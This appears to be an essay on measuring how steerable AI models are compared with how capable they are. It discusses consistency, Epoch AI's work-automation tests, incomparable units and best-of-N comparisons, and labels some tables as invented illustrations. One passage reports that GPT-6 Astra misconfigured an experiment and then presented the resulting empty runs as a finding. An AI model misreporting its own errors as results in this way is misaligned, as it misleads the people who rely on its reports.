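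Suppose an old model fails a difficult task in all five runs and a new one succeeds in four. Accuracy on that task rises by 80 points, but consistency drops from the highest possible score to the lowest. Consistency recovers only when a later model succeeds every time. On a benchmark with many tasks at the edge of what models can do, this effect alone could make consistency lag behind accuracy.

The lag still affects users, since someone who runs a task once wants to know whether it will work. In *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that outcome consistency ranges from 30% to 75%. But consistency is different from steerability, because an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five may understand the request every time.

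Within a model family, larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to do a task, so their behavior varies more from run to run.

They also respond to the objection that reliability is redundant because a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly reliable. They agree that it would be, but argue that two models with the same imperfect accuracy can behave very differently. One might always fail the same tasks, so users can learn to avoid them, while the other fails unpredictably. The same reply applies to steerability, which would need no separate score only if a model did everything asked of it, however it was asked.

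### Two models with about the same index

A recent test by Epoch AI seems to show that two models with about equal capability scores differ in how well they do what people ask.

Epoch gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% means it would be fine to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

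The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors. None of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index.

The gap is too large to ignore, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a measurement of steerability. One is that there are few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 11 in the October round. If the November round was of similar size, failing two tasks completely would lower a model's score by 18 points.

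Models with the same index can also have different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads Astra by 167 to 164. A research organisation's tasks may depend more on one model's skills than on the other's. The index is also inexact, since Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164.

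The requirements also test qualities other than steerability, such as scientific judgment. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Another case looks more like a steering failure. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The examples were part of the specification, and the model didn't follow them. But it may also have been unable to design a clean chart for that material. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. This finding is consistent with either explanation.

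Epoch could test the explanations by giving the models its grading requirements along with the task. If most of the 17-point gap disappeared, the weaker model had the skill to do the work but needed the requirements spelled out. If the gap remained, a lack of skill would be the more likely cause. Running each task several times, with the instructions worded differently, would also show how much of the gap was luck.

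### Units

People who claim that steerability lags behind capability usually assume that progress in the two can be compared. This requires comparable units, which the usual measures lack. The capabilities index has an arbitrary scale, time horizons are in hours, steering error is a distance between texts, and pass rates are percentages capped at 100.

Even two percentages may not be comparable. A rise from 90% to 95% in the per-constraint pass rate looks like a small improvement. But if a task has eight constraints and failures are independent, the share of tasks on which the model satisfies all of them rises from 43% to 66%. If failures always occur together, so that a model satisfies either all eight constraints or none, the share rises only from 90% to 95%:

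| Per-constraint pass rate | All eight constraints, independent failures | All eight constraints, failures always together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

Real models fall in between, since their failures cluster to some extent. The same improvement in following single constraints could therefore raise the chance that a model follows all eight of a user's constraints by anywhere from 5 to 23 percentage points.

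The choice of scale can even determine which measure lags. Suppose a new model raises its score on a difficult science test from 50% to 65% and its per-constraint pass rate from 90% to 95%. Capability gained three times as much in percentage points. But constraint failures fell by half and science errors by only 30%, so steerability gained more by that measure. Steerability also gained more in log-odds, the scale that METR uses for time horizons (0.75 against 0.62).

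Which of these scales is best depends on the purpose. If a person reads and corrects each answer, the number of failures is a reasonable measure of the work left. If a company wants to run an agent unattended, a better measure may be how often the agent gets through a whole day without a mistake, which depends heavily on the last few percentage points of reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own results. If agents' reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years, which the researchers consider unrealistic. They expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. If so, a plot of reliability percentages would flatten near 100% even if developers kept cutting failures at the same rate.

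### Comparisons that avoid the problem

One solution is to track the best-of-N comparison across releases, because it measures both qualities on the same tasks in the same units. For instruction following, researchers could record how often a model satisfies every constraint on a single try and how often at least one of eight tries does. These are invented results for three releases from one developer:

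| Release | Single try | Best of eight | Gap | Single try as a share of best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 57% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 25 points | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 92% | 32 points | 65% |

Single-try success improved with every release. It moved closer to what the model could produce from release 1 to release 2, then fell further behind from release 2 to release 3. Both the gap and the share show this pattern. If they showed different patterns, researchers would again have to choose a scale.

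The comparison also has the weaknesses of best-of-N. A larger gap might come from more varied answers rather than worse steering. To tell which, researchers would need to compare repeated tries at one wording with tries at several equivalent wordings, as in the rewording experiments.

The mix of tasks would also change between releases. A more capable model solves some new tasks on only one try in eight, which lowers its average share of successful tries even if it has become more reliable on the tasks it could already solve. Researchers could instead test every release on a fixed set of tasks that the oldest model solved at least once, using fresh attempts for every model. Because the oldest model could already solve these tasks, a rise in single-try success would mean that later models solve them more reliably.

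Capability and steerability can also be compared in units of time. Suppose the first model to pass half of a set of tasks with eight tries appears in January, and the first to do so with a single try appears in September, a lag of eight months. If the lag for a harder set a year later is four months, single-try performance is catching up. The lag would also depend on the number of tries and the difficulty of the tasks, so both would have to stay similar from one set to the next.

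Ranking models on each measure avoids the need for units. If one model is better on capability and another is better on steerability, changing the scale of either measure can't alter that. If there are more of these reversals than measurement error would produce, that is good evidence that capability and steerability are separate. But rankings can't show whether steerability is keeping pace over time, because the order can stay the same when every model improves.

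There is little data for comparing steerability and capability over time. Rabanser and colleagues compared pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, with the stricter pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, and found a persistent gap between what agents can do and what they do every time. Their tasks test general agent work rather than instruction following. Vasileva and, separately, Chang and colleagues used repeated attempts to test how well models follow a specification, but neither study did so across successive releases.
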